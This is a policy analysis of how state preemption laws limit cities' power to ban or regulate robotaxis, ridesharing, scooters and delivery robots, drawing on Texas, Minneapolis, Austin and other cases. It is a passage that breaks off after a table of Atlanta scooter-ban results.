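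HB 40 puts oil and gas operations under state authority and forbids cities to ban, limit or otherwise regulate them, which is full preemption. It makes an exception for rules about activity at or above the surface, such as traffic, noise, lights, emergency response and reasonable distances from buildings. These rules must be "commercially reasonable" and must not effectively prohibit an operation by a "reasonably prudent operator". For surface activity, Texas cities therefore have something close to a permit-but-not-prohibit clause, and the legislature supplied the definition that the Illinois clause lacks.

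A commercially reasonable rule is one that would let a reasonably prudent operator fully, effectively and economically develop the oil and gas. The standard is objective, so a company cannot defeat a noise limit by showing that it cannot afford sound barriers. HB 40 also presumes that a rule is commercially reasonable if it has been in force for at least five years and drilling has continued under it. A city regulating a service that arrived last month could not rely on such a presumption, because its rules would be too new.

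### Five rules for robotaxis

The four tests produce different results when a city regulates robotaxis. The table assumes a state that licenses driverless taxis and lets cities regulate but not ban them. It applies each test by analogy, because none of them was written for vehicles.

| Local rule | *Virgo* | FCC | Colorado | Texas HB 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of ten vehicles | Probably a regulation | Ban | Probably a ban | Ban |
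| Fee larger than the fare | Unclear | Ban, unless the city's costs are that high | Ban | Ban |
| No service near schools at arrival time | Regulation | Regulation | Regulation | Regulation |
| Human in the driver's seat | Depends on how the court defines the trade | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| 90-day pause after a death | Probably a regulation | Ban, unless an emergency justifies it | Unclear | Unclear |

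The school rule gets the same result under each test because it is narrow and has a plain safety purpose. But if a city defined "near" too broadly, the rule could go from managing traffic to banning robotaxis in the morning. Suppose a city of 54 square miles has 100 schools. If "near" means within 1,000 feet, the closed circles cover at most about 11 square miles, a fifth of the city. If it means within half a mile, the circles add up to about 79 square miles, more than the whole city, and a robotaxi could hardly move during the school run. A court applying *Virgo* would have to ask whether the city had closed a substantial and important part of itself, even for an hour.

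A cap of ten vehicles leaves the trade in existence, which may be enough under *Virgo*, but it would let a company do little more than test. According to *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026), Waymo began testing in Minneapolis and St. Paul with fewer than ten cars, and by September 2026 it had about 4,000 vehicles in 15 cities, an average of more than 260 in each. A company has to map the streets, lease a depot and pay remote staff whether it runs ten cars or 300, so a prudent operator would probably stay away. The cap also fails the FCC's test, which protects a company's ability to add capacity. If the city set the cap at 150 and promised to raise it when the company met safety targets, the cap might still fail the FCC's test but would probably pass the Texas test.

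The tests disagree most sharply over fees smaller than the one in the table. A $20 fee on a $15 ride would stop the service, and the only doubt under *Virgo* is whether a court would look past its form as a fee. But if robotaxis cost the city 30 cents a trip in kerb space and traffic officers, and the city charged $1, no company would leave over the extra 70 cents. The Texas test would therefore allow the fee, and *Virgo* presumably would too. The FCC's rule would forbid it because it exceeds the city's costs. If courts applied that rule to robotaxis, a city could recover its costs but could not use a charge to discourage empty cars from circling downtown.

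The 90-day pause stops the whole service temporarily, which the FCC's August 2018 order treats as a prohibition. The order's emergency exception requires a measure to be competitively neutral and limited to the affected area, which fits a flood better than a crash. If one company's car has killed someone, a neutral pause would have to stop its rivals too. The Colorado ruling is less clear. Fort Collins's moratorium was about twenty times as long, and the court put weight on its length, but a state that had already decided to let the cars back on the road could still argue that the city was impeding its policy. *Virgo* supports the pause most, because Lord Davey accepted restrictions of time where a city needed them to keep order, and a death is a better reason than any Toronto gave.

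An American state court reading a permit-but-not-prohibit clause would have good reasons not to adopt the FCC's test in full. Congress wrote "or have the effect of prohibiting", while the Illinois legislature wrote only "prohibiting". Tennessee's 2015 clause, which covered prohibition by "any other means", gives companies a somewhat stronger argument. The Texas approach seems the most sensible of the four for an undefined clause, since it would treat the $20 fee as a ban but not the 70-cent one. However, applying it requires knowing what a prudent robotaxi operator can afford, and the companies hold most of that information.

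### The Minneapolis ordinance

In 2026 Minneapolis nearly enacted a rule requiring a human in the driver's seat of automated vehicles. Minnesota had no statute on these vehicles, so no permit-but-not-prohibit clause or other express preemption applied. Waymo had been testing in the city since November 2025 with people behind the wheel, and it planned to carry passengers with no one in the driver's seat.

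Four Minneapolis council members proposed an ordinance in September. According to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026), companies would have needed a city licence, and each car would have needed a "human monitor" in the driver's seat, paid at least the minimum wage. The monitor would have needed a driving licence and, in the draft Rogelberg quoted, "immediate access to controls for steering, braking, and acceleration". The rules would have taken effect in October 2027.

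The policy was called "Workers Drive Minneapolis", according to KYMA's *Minneapolis Mayor vetoes new robotaxi rules* (2026), and its sponsors cited safety and jobs. Robin Wonsley, who co-wrote it, said Waymo's cars elsewhere had caused traffic jams, gotten in the way of first responders and passed school buses. She also wanted to protect the city's thousands of rideshare drivers.

The Minneapolis City Council passed the ordinance on 1 October. The next day, Mayor Jacob Frey explained his veto on television, saying that requiring a driver in a driverless car did not make sense (Longworth, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*, 2026). His office had already called the measure "a back door ban" and "bait" for the state to preempt the city (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday*, 2026). Frey wanted the state to take the lead. Waymo called the ordinance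 a "de facto ban".

The council's attempt to override the mayor's veto failed on 15 October, with 7 votes in favor and 5 against, when nine were needed (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). Wonsley had defended the ordinance as a minimum protection while the city worked on fuller rules, and the year's delay as time to adjust it. After the vote, she said the council's supporters of regulation would try again (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026).

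Frey's worry about preemption was reasonable, but the threat predated the ordinance. HF 3513, a bill to preempt the cities, was before the legislature months earlier. The Minnesota House's summary lists state preemption among the bill's purposes. In a letter to the House transport committee on 3 March, the city's lobbyist, Huser (2026), opposed the section that would have ended all municipal regulation of automated vehicles, arguing that robotaxi networks resemble taxis and ridesharing and need a similar level of local authority. Legislators of both parties agreed that the state needed rules, but they could not agree on safety or jobs, and no bill passed. Another House bill would have required a human safety operator in the vehicle as a condition of a state permit. A state can impose that rule without raising the question of effective prohibition, because a state may ban robotaxis.

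Whether the ordinance was a ban depends partly on what Minnesota law already allowed, which the state's politicians disagreed about. Some council members believed that, with no rules in place, companies could legally run cars without drivers. State senator Scott Dibble, who was drafting statewide legislation, believed they could not, because the state's driving laws assume a driver, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026). If Dibble was right, the ordinance took away no right that Waymo had under state law. It would have had an effect only once the state legalized driverless cars, and a court could then have found that it defeated the new law's purpose.

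Waymo could physically have complied, since its test cars already had people in the driver's seat. But a monitor who earns $16 an hour and covers two trips an hour adds $8 to every trip, and the company would still be paying for the sensors and computers. A prudent operator would have little reason to offer the service on those terms, so the ordinance looks like a ban under both the Texas test and the FCC's. KYMA listed Amazon's Zoox and Tesla's Cybercab among the services that the ordinance would have covered. Both companies designed those vehicles without steering wheels or pedals, so a monitor would have had no controls to reach. Unless the makers redesigned them, the ordinance was a ban on those two vehicles under any test.

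How *Virgo* applies to Waymo is less certain, because it depends on whether the trade is defined as carrying passengers in cars that steer themselves or as carrying them without a driver. The first could have continued with monitors on board, but the ordinance ended the second. Some customers would see a ride without a driver as a different service. Justin Salisbury, a blind resident, told the council that drivers sometimes cancel his rides suddenly and that he wondered whether his disability was the reason. He said he might choose a car without a driver if he could.

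Under a clause like the Illinois one, the ordinance would probably have failed, though perhaps not because it was a ban. The clause protects the use of vehicles "equipped with" an automated driving system, and a Waymo with a monitor is still such a vehicle, so the city could reasonably have argued that it had prohibited nothing. But the only local power that Illinois expressly preserves is traffic control, which does not cover protecting drivers' jobs or setting a minimum wage for monitors. The city would have had to rely on its home-rule powers for those terms, and the terms would have been inconsistent with the state's code once the state allowed driverless operation. The city licence might have survived on its own if it had only registered the companies and collected a modest fee.

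Minneapolis could have written a monitor rule with a better chance of surviving in court. Waymo was in the city partly to learn to drive in winter, so the rule could have required a monitor only in the first winter, or until a company had driven a set number of miles on snow without a serious fault. A court could have checked that rule's safety purpose, and a prudent operator could have planned for its end. But it would not have protected the rideshare drivers for long, and protecting them was half of what the sponsors wanted.

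## Ridesharing: what the power to refuse is worth in a negotiation

The power to refuse a service helps a city negotiate, and the city seldom has to use it, because companies that need permission will often accept conditions to get it. Uber and Lyft spent much of the 2010s bargaining with American cities over such conditions, and when they disliked the terms, they went to state legislatures.

State statutes call ridesharing firms transportation network companies (TNCs). Most of these statutes fully preempt local regulation, so cities can neither ban the service nor regulate it. A city under a permit-but-not-prohibit clause would therefore keep more power than most cities kept over Uber.

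### The bargain in numbers

As an illustration, suppose a ridesharing firm wants to enter a city. Under the state's rules alone, the firm would gain $10 million a year and the city would lose $2 million, perhaps through heavier traffic. The service is still worth having, because together they would gain $8 million.

If the city can refuse, neither side gets anything without a deal. An equal split of the 8 gives each side 4, so the firm pays the city 6.

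Under the clause, the city cannot refuse, but it may impose costs on the firm. If these costs can reach 3 before a court would call them an effective prohibition, and the firm pays them to the city, the firm keeps 7 and the city ends with 1. Under full preemption, the firm keeps all 10 and the city loses 2.

| What the city may do | Firm | City |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, and bargain over terms | 4 | 4 |
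| Impose costs of up to 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Recover only its own costs of 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Nothing (full preemption) | 10 | −2 |

In this example the city loses 3 when it loses the power to ban, and another 3 when it loses the power to regulate. The size of the first loss depends entirely on what courts count as effective prohibition. If they let a city recover only its own costs, as the Federal Communications Commission does with antenna fees, the city breaks even. If they allowed charges of up to 6, the clause would be worth as much to the city as the power to refuse.

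The example leaves out two things that mattered in practice. First, many local rules do not bring the city any money. A background check, for instance, costs the firm money but benefits the city only if it makes passengers safer. Second, the example treats the firm as a newcomer. Once residents depend on a service, the firm can bargain by threatening to leave.

### Austin's fingerprint rule

Uber and Lyft began operating in Austin, Texas, in 2014 and screened drivers by searching commercial databases of criminal records. Ann Kitchen, a council member, wanted the city to require fingerprint checks as well, because a fingerprint shows that the records belong to the person applying. Uber's policy lead objected that some records show an arrest but not whether it led to a conviction, so a fingerprint check could wrongly count against a driver.

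Other Texas cities had already tried fingerprint rules. The Daily Texan (2015) reported that Uber left San Antonio over its rule in April 2015 and came back in October, after the council had made the checks voluntary. Riders there could use the app to choose a driver who had passed a fingerprint check. Houston kept its rule. According to The Texas Tribune (2015), Lyft pulled out, while Uber stayed but complained that it had fewer drivers in Houston than in Austin, a much smaller city.

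Austin's council passed its ordinance by 9 votes to 2 in December 2015. According to Austin Monitor (2015), drivers who had passed a fingerprint check would have to account for 25 percent of a company's hours or miles by May 2016, 50 percent by August, 85 percent by December and 99 percent by February 2017. The ordinance did not require any individual driver to give fingerprints. It also charged the companies an annual fee, required more data from them and forbade drivers to stop in travel lanes for passengers. The council postponed setting the penalties.

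The council had planned a stricter rule, but the Austin Chronicle reported that officials softened it at the last minute because they feared the companies would leave before anyone else could meet the demand. The police chief said the worst outcome would be to lose 10,000 drivers, Uber's figure for its workforce in the city. So the threat to leave had won the companies a weaker rule before the council voted.

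Uber and Lyft wanted more, and a political committee they backed gathered signatures to put a repeal, Proposition 1, on the May 2016 ballot. The committee spent more than $8 million, against about $125,000 for the main opposition group, according to Austin Monitor's *Prop 1 ride-hailing measure is soundly defeated* (2016). Fortune's *Here's Why Uber and Lyft May Leave Austin* (2016) called the race the most expensive in the city's history. The companies lost, 56 percent to 44, on a turnout of about 17 percent, and stopped service two days later, on 9 May.

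Austin had not banned either company, and the mayor said both were welcome to stay. But Lyft said the council's rules "don't allow true ridesharing to operate", which amounts to a claim of effective prohibition.

Other firms soon gave reason to doubt that claim. GetMe had accepted fingerprinting before the ordinance passed. Fare, Fasten and a nonprofit called RideAustin started within about five weeks of the exit. RideAustin had $7 million from local technology investors, and by November 2016 it had 47 percent of the replacement market, with Fasten at 35 percent and Fare at 13. A year after the exit, RideAustin was completing about 59,000 rides a week. Under the Texas test for oil wells, the question would be whether a prudent operator could run a service under Austin's rule, and evidently one could.

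The service was worse, however. The RideAustin and Fasten apps both crashed in March 2017 during South by Southwest, the city's largest festival, according to Axios' *What Minneapolis can learn from Uber and Lyft's year-long exit in Austin* (2024), written when Uber and Lyft were threatening to leave Minneapolis. RideAustin's founders said they had to improvise on a small budget. The crashes probably had more to do with the firms' age and size than with fingerprint checks, but they still affected riders.

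### What the exit did to travel

Hampshire, Simek and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Impact of an Unanticipated Suspension of Ride-Sourcing in Austin, Texas*, surveyed 1,840 former Uber and Lyft users online. They asked about each person's last trip with either company and how that person had made the same kind of trip since. About 42 percent had switched to another ridesharing firm, 41 percent to a personal vehicle, and only 3 percent to public transport. About 9 percent said they had bought an additional vehicle because of the suspension.

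The average number of such trips also fell, from 5.65 a month to 2.01, according to the University of Michigan's *Evidence that Uber, Lyft reduce car ownership* (2017). The survey relied on people's memories, and those who missed Uber most may have been the most eager to answer it. Robert Hampshire, the lead author, said that the results did not apply to the whole of Austin or to other cities.

Traffic moved a little faster without Uber and Lyft. Tarduno (2022), in *Essays in Environmental and Public Economics*, used data from roadside sensors that time vehicles between two points by detecting Bluetooth signals from phones and car systems. On 79 stretches of road with reliable readings, he compared the change in speeds after 9 May 2016 with the change after the same date in 2015, when both companies operated all year. He ended the comparison at 1 August, before the replacement firms had grown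 enough to distort it.

Between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., speeds rose by about 2.3 percent. To check whether the rise was due to chance, Tarduno used a related test that looks for a sudden jump in speeds on a given date. He ran it for 9 May 2016, the day of the exit, and for 134 other dates, only five of which showed a larger improvement. He estimated that the slowdown caused by Uber and Lyft had cost $33 million to $52 million a year, or 4 to 6 percent of the area's total congestion costs.

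That cost was about as large as his rough estimate of what riders gained from the two companies. If one counts only riders and other road users, the city's figure in the illustration would be close to zero instead of −2, and Austin as a whole would lose little by refusing the service. But the gains went to riders, while the slower traffic affected everyone on the road. The average speed in Tarduno's sample was about 20 miles per hour, so a 2.3 percent improvement is less than half a mile per hour. Few drivers would have noticed it, but anyone who opened the Uber app on 10 May saw that there were no cars.

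### The legislature overrides the city

A Republican state senator announced ridesharing legislation the day after the Austin vote. Two bills filed that November died in committee, according to Ballotpedia's *Ridesharing preemption conflicts between state and local governments*, but a third, House Bill 100, passed. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 29 May 2017. The law overrode the rules in Austin, Houston and Corpus Christi, and Uber and Lyft returned to Austin at once.

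The Texas Legislature's *Transportation Network and Delivery Network Companies* now makes regulating TNCs "an exclusive power and function of this state". A city may not tax the companies, license them, set their rates or impose "operational or entry requirements". It may still enforce traffic rules that apply to all drivers.

Many riders who had used Austin's local apps for a year left them when Uber and Lyft returned. RideAustin's weekly rides fell immediately from 59,000 to 26,000, and to 22,000 a week later, Government Technology reported. The company was cutting staff by June, according to The Texas Tribune (2017). Its chief executive blamed Uber and Lyft's brand recognition and discounts. Nonprofit Quarterly found that three other local firms had closed. RideAustin shut down in June 2020 after 3 million rides, according to CultureMap Austin's *Austin ride-hailing service permanently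 drives out of business* (2020).

The prospect of a state law weakened Austin's bargaining position long before the governor signed anything. In the illustration, suppose both sides expect a 50% chance that the legislature will step in if they fail to agree. Without a deal, the firm now expects 5 and the city −1, for a total of 4. A deal is still worth 8 in total, so splitting the extra 4 equally gives the firm 7 and the city 1. The city also got 1 under the clause with a limit of 3, so a power to refuse that the legislature may cancel can be worth only as much as a modest power to regulate that it will leave alone.

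Portland, Oregon, had a stronger bargaining position. Uber started there illegally in 2014, then agreed to suspend service for several months while the city wrote its rules, according to Mobility Lab's *Uber and Lyft are lobbying states to prohibit local regulation* (2018). The rules required detailed trip data and wheelchair-accessible rides "within a reasonable time". Uber accepted both requirements and resumed service.

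A state bill to override Portland nearly undid the deal in 2017. The bill collapsed after The New York Times revealed that Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify city inspectors and show them cars that did not exist. Portland therefore kept its terms partly because of a scandal it could not have counted on.

### How far the state laws spread

Colorado passed the first state law preempting local ridesharing rules in 2014. By May 2017, 37 states had preempted some or all local authority, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *State vs. Local Control at the Center of Legislative Debates* (2017). By August, the institute counted 33 states with explicit preemption and seven with partial preemption. Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues counted 41 states in *Uber State Interference* (January 2018). They were writing for labour groups that opposed these laws, and reported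 that Uber had 370 active lobbyists in 44 states in 2016. Racabi, a labour-law scholar at Cornell, later counted 42 states.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Preemption Map Data*, the newest of these tallies, lists ridesharing laws in 44 states, the latest from 2022. The laws differ widely. California's law only stops cities from requiring a driver to hold more than one business licence, Maryland's limits local taxes, and South Dakota's concerns insurance. Without those three, the total is 41. The table has no ridesharing entry for Illinois or Oregon.

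Some of the 41 let cities keep some of their old powers. Kentucky bars local fees and taxes but lets its larger cities set standards for drivers and issue permits to those who qualify. Louisiana allows local governments only a per-trip fee. Pennsylvania's ban on local taxes and licences does not apply to Philadelphia, which has much more power over Uber than over Waymo.

Texas's law on airport rides comes closest to a permit-but-not-prohibit clause. An airport may regulate rides that transportation network companies provide to and from its terminals, and may charge a "reasonable fee", as long as its rules do not conflict with state law or add to the state's requirements for drivers. The law does not mention a power to turn the companies away. Austin's airport can therefore charge Uber a fee but cannot require its drivers to be fingerprinted.

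### Bans without rules, and rules without a ban

Alabama, Alaska and New York let local governments ban TNCs but not regulate them. Under Alabama's 2018 law, a city may not tax or license a TNC or set its rates, but it may prohibit rides that start within its limits. New York's 2017 law gives the same power to counties and to cities of more than 100,000 people, and leaves New York City under its own rules. In Alaska, local voters must ratify a ban at a regular election.

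The Alabama and New York bans apply only to pick-ups. If one New York county banned pick-ups and its neighbour did not, residents of the first county could take an Uber home from the neighbouring county but could not take one out of their own.

In the illustration, a city with a ban-only law loses 2 if it allows the service and nothing if it bans it, so it would ban it. The firm would pay to avoid a ban, but the law forbids the city to charge it. They would miss a bargain worth 8 unless they could reach a voluntary agreement. New York's law makes such an agreement risky because it also forbids local governments to impose "any other limitations or restrictions" on a TNC, and a court might treat a payment made under threat of a ban as one of these.

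If residents gain from ridesharing even under the state's rules, the city has no reason to ban it. The firm knows this, so the power to ban gives the city no extra bargaining power. Many places in upstate New York, where the 2017 law had only just made ridesharing legal, were probably in this position.

It is hard to establish how often localities have used these bans. The Economic Policy Institute, Racabi and Mobility Lab all note that localities have this power, but none reports a locality using it. Even a complete list of bans would miss any town that got what it wanted by raising the possibility of one.

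Illinois did the opposite of Alabama and set a minimum that cities can exceed. Its ridesharing act, as Racabi quotes it, bars local governments from regulating TNCs "in a manner that is less restrictive" than the state does. Chicago has gone further than the state by charging fees on rides. Tarduno lists it with New York and San Francisco among the cities that had put congestion fees on TNC trips by 2020.

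That sentence doesn't cap what a city may demand, so Illinois cities with home rule kept most of their bargaining power over Uber. They probably couldn't refuse it altogether, but they may not need to. In the illustration, a city that can impose costs of 6 does as well as one that can refuse. The same legislature gave Chicago much less control over automated vehicles.

### What cities lost, and what the companies offered instead

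Cities under full preemption lost their say over who may drive. In Texas, a ridesharing company must now search a commercial database of criminal records and two sex-offender websites, and review the applicant's driving record. It must repeat the criminal check every year. A conviction for theft, fraud or violence in the past seven years rules a driver out. The legislature amended this section of the law in 2025 but still does not require fingerprints.

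Houston's experience is the best evidence for the stricter check. In a letter quoted by The Texas Tribune (2015), Houston Mayor Annise Parker told Austin's council that in the first ten months of Houston's rule, fingerprint checks had found criminal histories in several applicants who had passed a commercial check. Commercial checks therefore miss some people, but "several" is not a rate, and the letter does not show that those applicants would have harmed anyone. Fingerprint checks also cannot flag drivers who have no record.

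In December 2015, Austin police were investigating more than a handful of sexual assault claims against ridesharing drivers, according to The Austin Chronicle. Nobody in the dispute could say how many of those drivers a fingerprint check would have stopped. The city and the companies both relied on plausible accounts of how screening works, not on a comparison of assaults with and without fingerprint checks. Such a comparison would have been possible while Texas cities had different rules, but the 2017 law ended those differences.

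The evidence is much clearer that cities also lost trip data. Most states ask for company records only when someone complains or when they audit a random sample. Mobility Lab, a programme of Arlington County, Virginia, reported that only six states had more extensive arrangements. A city planner who wants to know whether Uber is taking riders from a bus route needs totals by neighbourhood and hour, not the record of one disputed trip. The failed Oregon bill would have eliminated Portland's data rule and contained no similar requirement.

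A 2019 bill in the Washington State House of Representatives, *HB 2039*, shows that a state can take over regulation without cutting cities off from the data. It would have required companies to report quarterly to any city of more than 200,000 people that asked. The reports would have covered trips by postal code, collisions, crimes, requests for accessible vehicles, and the share of all ride requests in each postal code that went unmet. Large cities could also have received 10 cents a ride to improve transport for disabled people. In 2022, Washington preempted local regulation with a law that lets large cities keep collecting their existing charges but not raise them.

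Wheelchair access suffered for a similar reason. New York City and Portland required companies to provide accessible rides promptly. Most state laws require only that passengers be able to request an accessible vehicle in the app, not that the company have one. States usually require companies to adopt a policy against discrimination, a duty that Borkholder and colleagues call unenforceable. Companies have little commercial reason to supply costly vehicles for a small number of trips, so they probably won't do it without a rule.

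The companies replied that a single set of rules lets a driver work in both San Antonio and Austin and lets a service spread to towns that would never write an ordinance. The second argument is strong in New York, where state law opened everywhere outside New York City to ridesharing. It is weaker in Texas, where the Texas A&M institute found it unclear whether local rules had slowed the industry's growth much, since the companies were already complying with ordinances in many cities.

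Wider service may also save lives. Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis's *Ridesharing's Effect on Alcohol-Related US Traffic Fatalities* (NBER, 2021) found that alcohol-related traffic deaths fell by 6 percent in areas where ridesharing became available. Austin police made 359 drunk-driving arrests in May 2016, when the companies left, compared with 334 a year earlier, but CityLab (2016) thought the numbers too small and the period too short to mean much.

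A 6 percent fall in such deaths is a serious argument against driving ridesharing out of a city, and a council that bargains hard risks doing that. It is a much weaker argument against requiring fingerprints, because RideAustin and Fasten were also taking people home from bars. A rule puts lives at risk only if it leaves too few cars available at closing time.

Since September 2025, Texas has applied the same chapter of its code to companies that sell rides in automated vehicles. The driver checks that Austin and Uber disputed do not apply to a car with no driver. But the chapter still prohibits local taxes, permits and entry requirements, so Austin may not ask Waymo for any of the terms it once asked of Uber.

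## Scooters and delivery robots: what local trials and bans taught

Texas ended the chance to compare its cities' ridesharing rules when it overrode them in 2017. Shared electric scooters spread across the country from 2018, followed by small delivery robots, and many cities kept the power to refuse both. San Francisco cleared scooters off its streets, Knoxville banned delivery robots, and Chicago allowed robots under a trial that will lapse unless the council renews it. Most of the laws in this section left cities free to ban, so these cases show how cities use the power that a permit-but-not-prohibit clause takes away.

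### What counts as an experiment

In the strict sense, a policy experiment needs a rule that varies between places or over time, a measured outcome, and a comparison that shows what would have happened without the rule. People also use the word "experiment" more loosely, for almost any new local rule.

It is hard to tell how many injuries delivery robots cause without comparing cities that have them with cities that don't. Suppose sidewalk injuries rise from 100 a year to 130 after robots arrive in a city. The robots may have caused all 30 extra injuries, or a snowy winter may have. If a neighbouring city that refused robots had the same winter and went from 100 injuries to 120, the robots probably account for about 10 of the 30. Researchers call this difference in differences, because it subtracts one change from the other: (130 − 100) − (120 − 100) = 10.

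The figure of 20 comes from the neighbouring city, which refused the robots. The method works only if injuries in both cities would have changed by the same amount without robots. That is often doubtful, because cities that refuse a service may have narrower sidewalks or older residents than cities that welcome it. But if a state forbids every city to refuse, researchers may only be able to compare places with many robots to places with fewer.

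Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis gave local experiments their usual name, "laboratories", in his 1932 dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. The Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required ice makers to hold a licence and let a state commission refuse one where existing firms already met demand. Brandeis argued that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory" without risk to the rest of the country. The experiment he defended let a state keep new businesses out, though lawyers usually quote him in support of trying new things. He was writing about states, and his argument gives a city no protection from its own legislature.

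Susan Rose-Ackerman, an economist and legal scholar, argued in 1980 that local governments would run too few experiments, because the officials who try something bear the political risk of failure while other governments can copy a success for free. Suppose a trial would cost its host city $3 million and the result would be worth $2 million to each of ten cities. The trial would be worth $20 million in all, but no city would run it alone. If the result were worth $4 million to each, any city would gain $1 million by going first but $4 million by waiting for a neighbour to do it.

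*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), by Steven Callander and Bård Harstad, is a mathematical model of districts that choose both whether to experiment and which policy to try. A district that wants its neighbours to run their own trials can choose a policy they would not want to copy. The districts' policies then differ too much, and the districts learn less from one another. Callander and Harstad's remedy is for the central government to impose a single policy after the districts have experimented, which gives each district a reason to try something that could become the common rule.

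Scooters fit the theory only in part. Finding places to go first was easy, because companies paid for the scooters and often did not wait for an invitation. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *State and Local Survey of Laws Regulating Escooter Sharing Services* (2021) reports that shared scooters, bikes and similar services were running in 46 states by January 2021. Careful measurement was much scarcer. It costs a city money, and most of the benefit goes to other cities.

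### Scooter laws that left the power to ban

Wisconsin Statutes' *Authority to regulate electric scooters* (2020) generally requires cities and counties to regulate scooters like bicycles, but lets them "restrict or prohibit" short-term commercial rental. A Wisconsin city can therefore ban scooter rentals while residents still ride their own scooters.

New York goes further and lets a city, town or village prohibit scooters entirely if it posts adequate signs outside its boundaries (New York State Senate, *Traffic laws apply to persons operating electric scooters; local laws*, 2020). The law has an odd exception for Nassau and Suffolk, the suburban counties on Long Island. A village there may not set a scooter speed limit or require helmets until the county has adopted its own scooter law, but it may ban scooters before then.

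In Alabama, a rental company needs permission from the county or municipality to put scooters on public roads, so a town that does nothing in effect bans them. When Morgan Lewis surveyed the state, Huntsville and Auburn did not allow scooters because they considered them unsafe, and Birmingham was preparing a limited rollout after an earlier ban. Louisiana's scooter law let local governments "limit or prohibit" scooters in any area under their jurisdiction. The state's legislature removed similar wording from its delivery-robot law in 2026.

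Arkansas is the hardest to classify. Under the section reproduced in PocketLaw's *Local authority regulation of electric motorized scooters*, a local authority may set "reasonable standards, rules, or regulations" for the safe operation of scooters and their presence on public property. The section neither allows nor forbids a ban. A court that followed *Toronto v Virgo* would probably hold that a power to regulate the presence of scooters assumes some will be present, and the word "reasonable" supports that reading. So Arkansas probably prevents a citywide ban, but only by implication, and Little Rock could argue that its general powers over its streets allow one. A city could much more easily defend keeping scooters out of a single park.

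The Arkansas section also lets cities require anonymized data on every trip that starts or ends within their limits. Cities must treat the data as trade secrets and may not release them publicly without aggregating or anonymizing them.

In 2019, a California bill, Assembly Bill 1112, would have barred local scooter rules "requiring operation below cost". *State Preemption and Electric Scooters* (Brasuell, 2019) reports a warning from the transport writer David Zipper that this wording could stop Oakland from requiring companies to place half of their scooters in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. He also feared the bill would threaten fleet caps and the collection of trip data. The bill never became law. In 2020 the legislature instead passed Assembly Bill 1286, which requires a company to get a permit from the city or county, or sign an agreement with it, before putting scooters on the street.

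### San Francisco, Portland and Chicago try scooters

Bird, Lime and Spin put scooters on San Francisco's sidewalks in spring 2018 without asking the city. Residents complained that scooters blocked doorways and that people rode them on the sidewalk. The city created a permit requirement and ordered the companies to remove their scooters by 4 June. Twelve companies applied for permits. The city chose two that had not joined the spring launch, Scoot and Skip, and let each run up to 625 scooters from 15 October. A longer trial with more operators began a year later and ran until January 2021.

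San Francisco had no legal scooter rentals for a little over four months. This strengthened the city's bargaining position more than it added to the city's knowledge, since stopping the old service did not by itself produce any measurements. The gap had a larger effect on the companies. Ali Kashani, who runs the delivery-robot company Serve Robotics, told Supply Chain Dive that his firm does not act first and ask for forgiveness later, and noted that the rapid spread of scooters had turned the public against them.

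Portland, Oregon, designed its trial to produce evidence. For 120 days from July 2018, it let three companies run a little over 2,000 scooters between them. It required them to share trip data and to place some scooters in East Portland, a poorer area with fewer transport options. Riders took about 700,000 trips. In the city's survey, 34 percent of local riders said they would otherwise have driven or taken a taxi, Uber or Lyft for their last trip. The county's health department counted 176 visits to emergency rooms and urgent-care clinics for scooter injuries, about ten a week, compared with fewer than one a week before the trial.

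Portland's scooter trial led to about 2.5 injury visits for every 10,000 trips, a rate other cities could use for comparison. Injury visits rose too sharply from the weeks before the scooters arrived for the weather to explain the increase. The estimate of how many car trips the scooters replaced is less reliable, because it depends on what riders said they would have done otherwise. The trip data also let Portland check whether the companies were serving East Portland as promised, and it showed that they sometimes were not.

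In its first scooter trial, in 2019, Chicago allowed ten companies up to 250 scooters each for four months. In its second, from August to December 2020, it allowed three companies a total of 10,000 and began requiring riders to lock each scooter to a fixed object, such as a bike rack, at the end of the trip. The lock rule was a sensible response to complaints about blocked sidewalks. But the second trial had four times as many scooters, covered a much larger area and took place during the pandemic, so comparing the two trials cannot isolate the effect of the locks.

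Scooters stayed in Chicago, and in early December 2026 a council committee was due to consider extending Lyft's contract to run the city's bike and scooter scheme, according to CBS News' *Lyft/Divvy scooter and bike contract extension, gun detection tech are top-of-mind*.

Boulder, Colorado, stopped issuing business licences to scooter companies in May 2019, then approved a trial in September 2020. The trial was limited to one company, a fixed area and a set period, and the company had to share its data. The council kept the right to end the trial if accidents increased.

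### Atlanta's night-time ban

Atlanta's night-time ban is the most carefully measured scooter rule, although the city did not plan it as an experiment. From 9 August 2019, the city banned the rental of scooters and electric bikes from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Atlanta was one of many US cities that restricted them after a rise in accidents and hospital visits, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which supported research on the ban. The companies switched off their scooters remotely each night, so almost nobody could break the rule.

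In *Impacts of micromobility on car displacement with evidence from a natural experiment* (2022), Omar Asensio and his colleagues at Georgia Tech used the ban to test whether scooters replace cars. Car traffic should have slowed if riders switched to driving or Uber, but not if they walked or took the train. The team had no data on individual scooter trips, so they measured traffic using Uber's records of average travel times between neighbourhoods from 7 p.m. to midnight. Their 47,477 observations covered 45 days before and after the ban began.

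The study made three comparisons. The first was between Midtown, in the city centre, and Cumberland, a similar area outside the ban, with further checks against two other areas. The second was between the areas around train stations inside the ban zone and those around stations outside it on the same network. The third was between traffic leaving Mercedes-Benz Stadium on soccer match days before the ban and after it.

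| Comparison | Added minutes per mile | Standard error | Increase in travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midtown | 0.241 | 0.035 | 9.9% |
| Train stations | 0.255 | 0.051 | 10.5% |
| Soccer match days | 0.886 | 0.169 | 36.5% |

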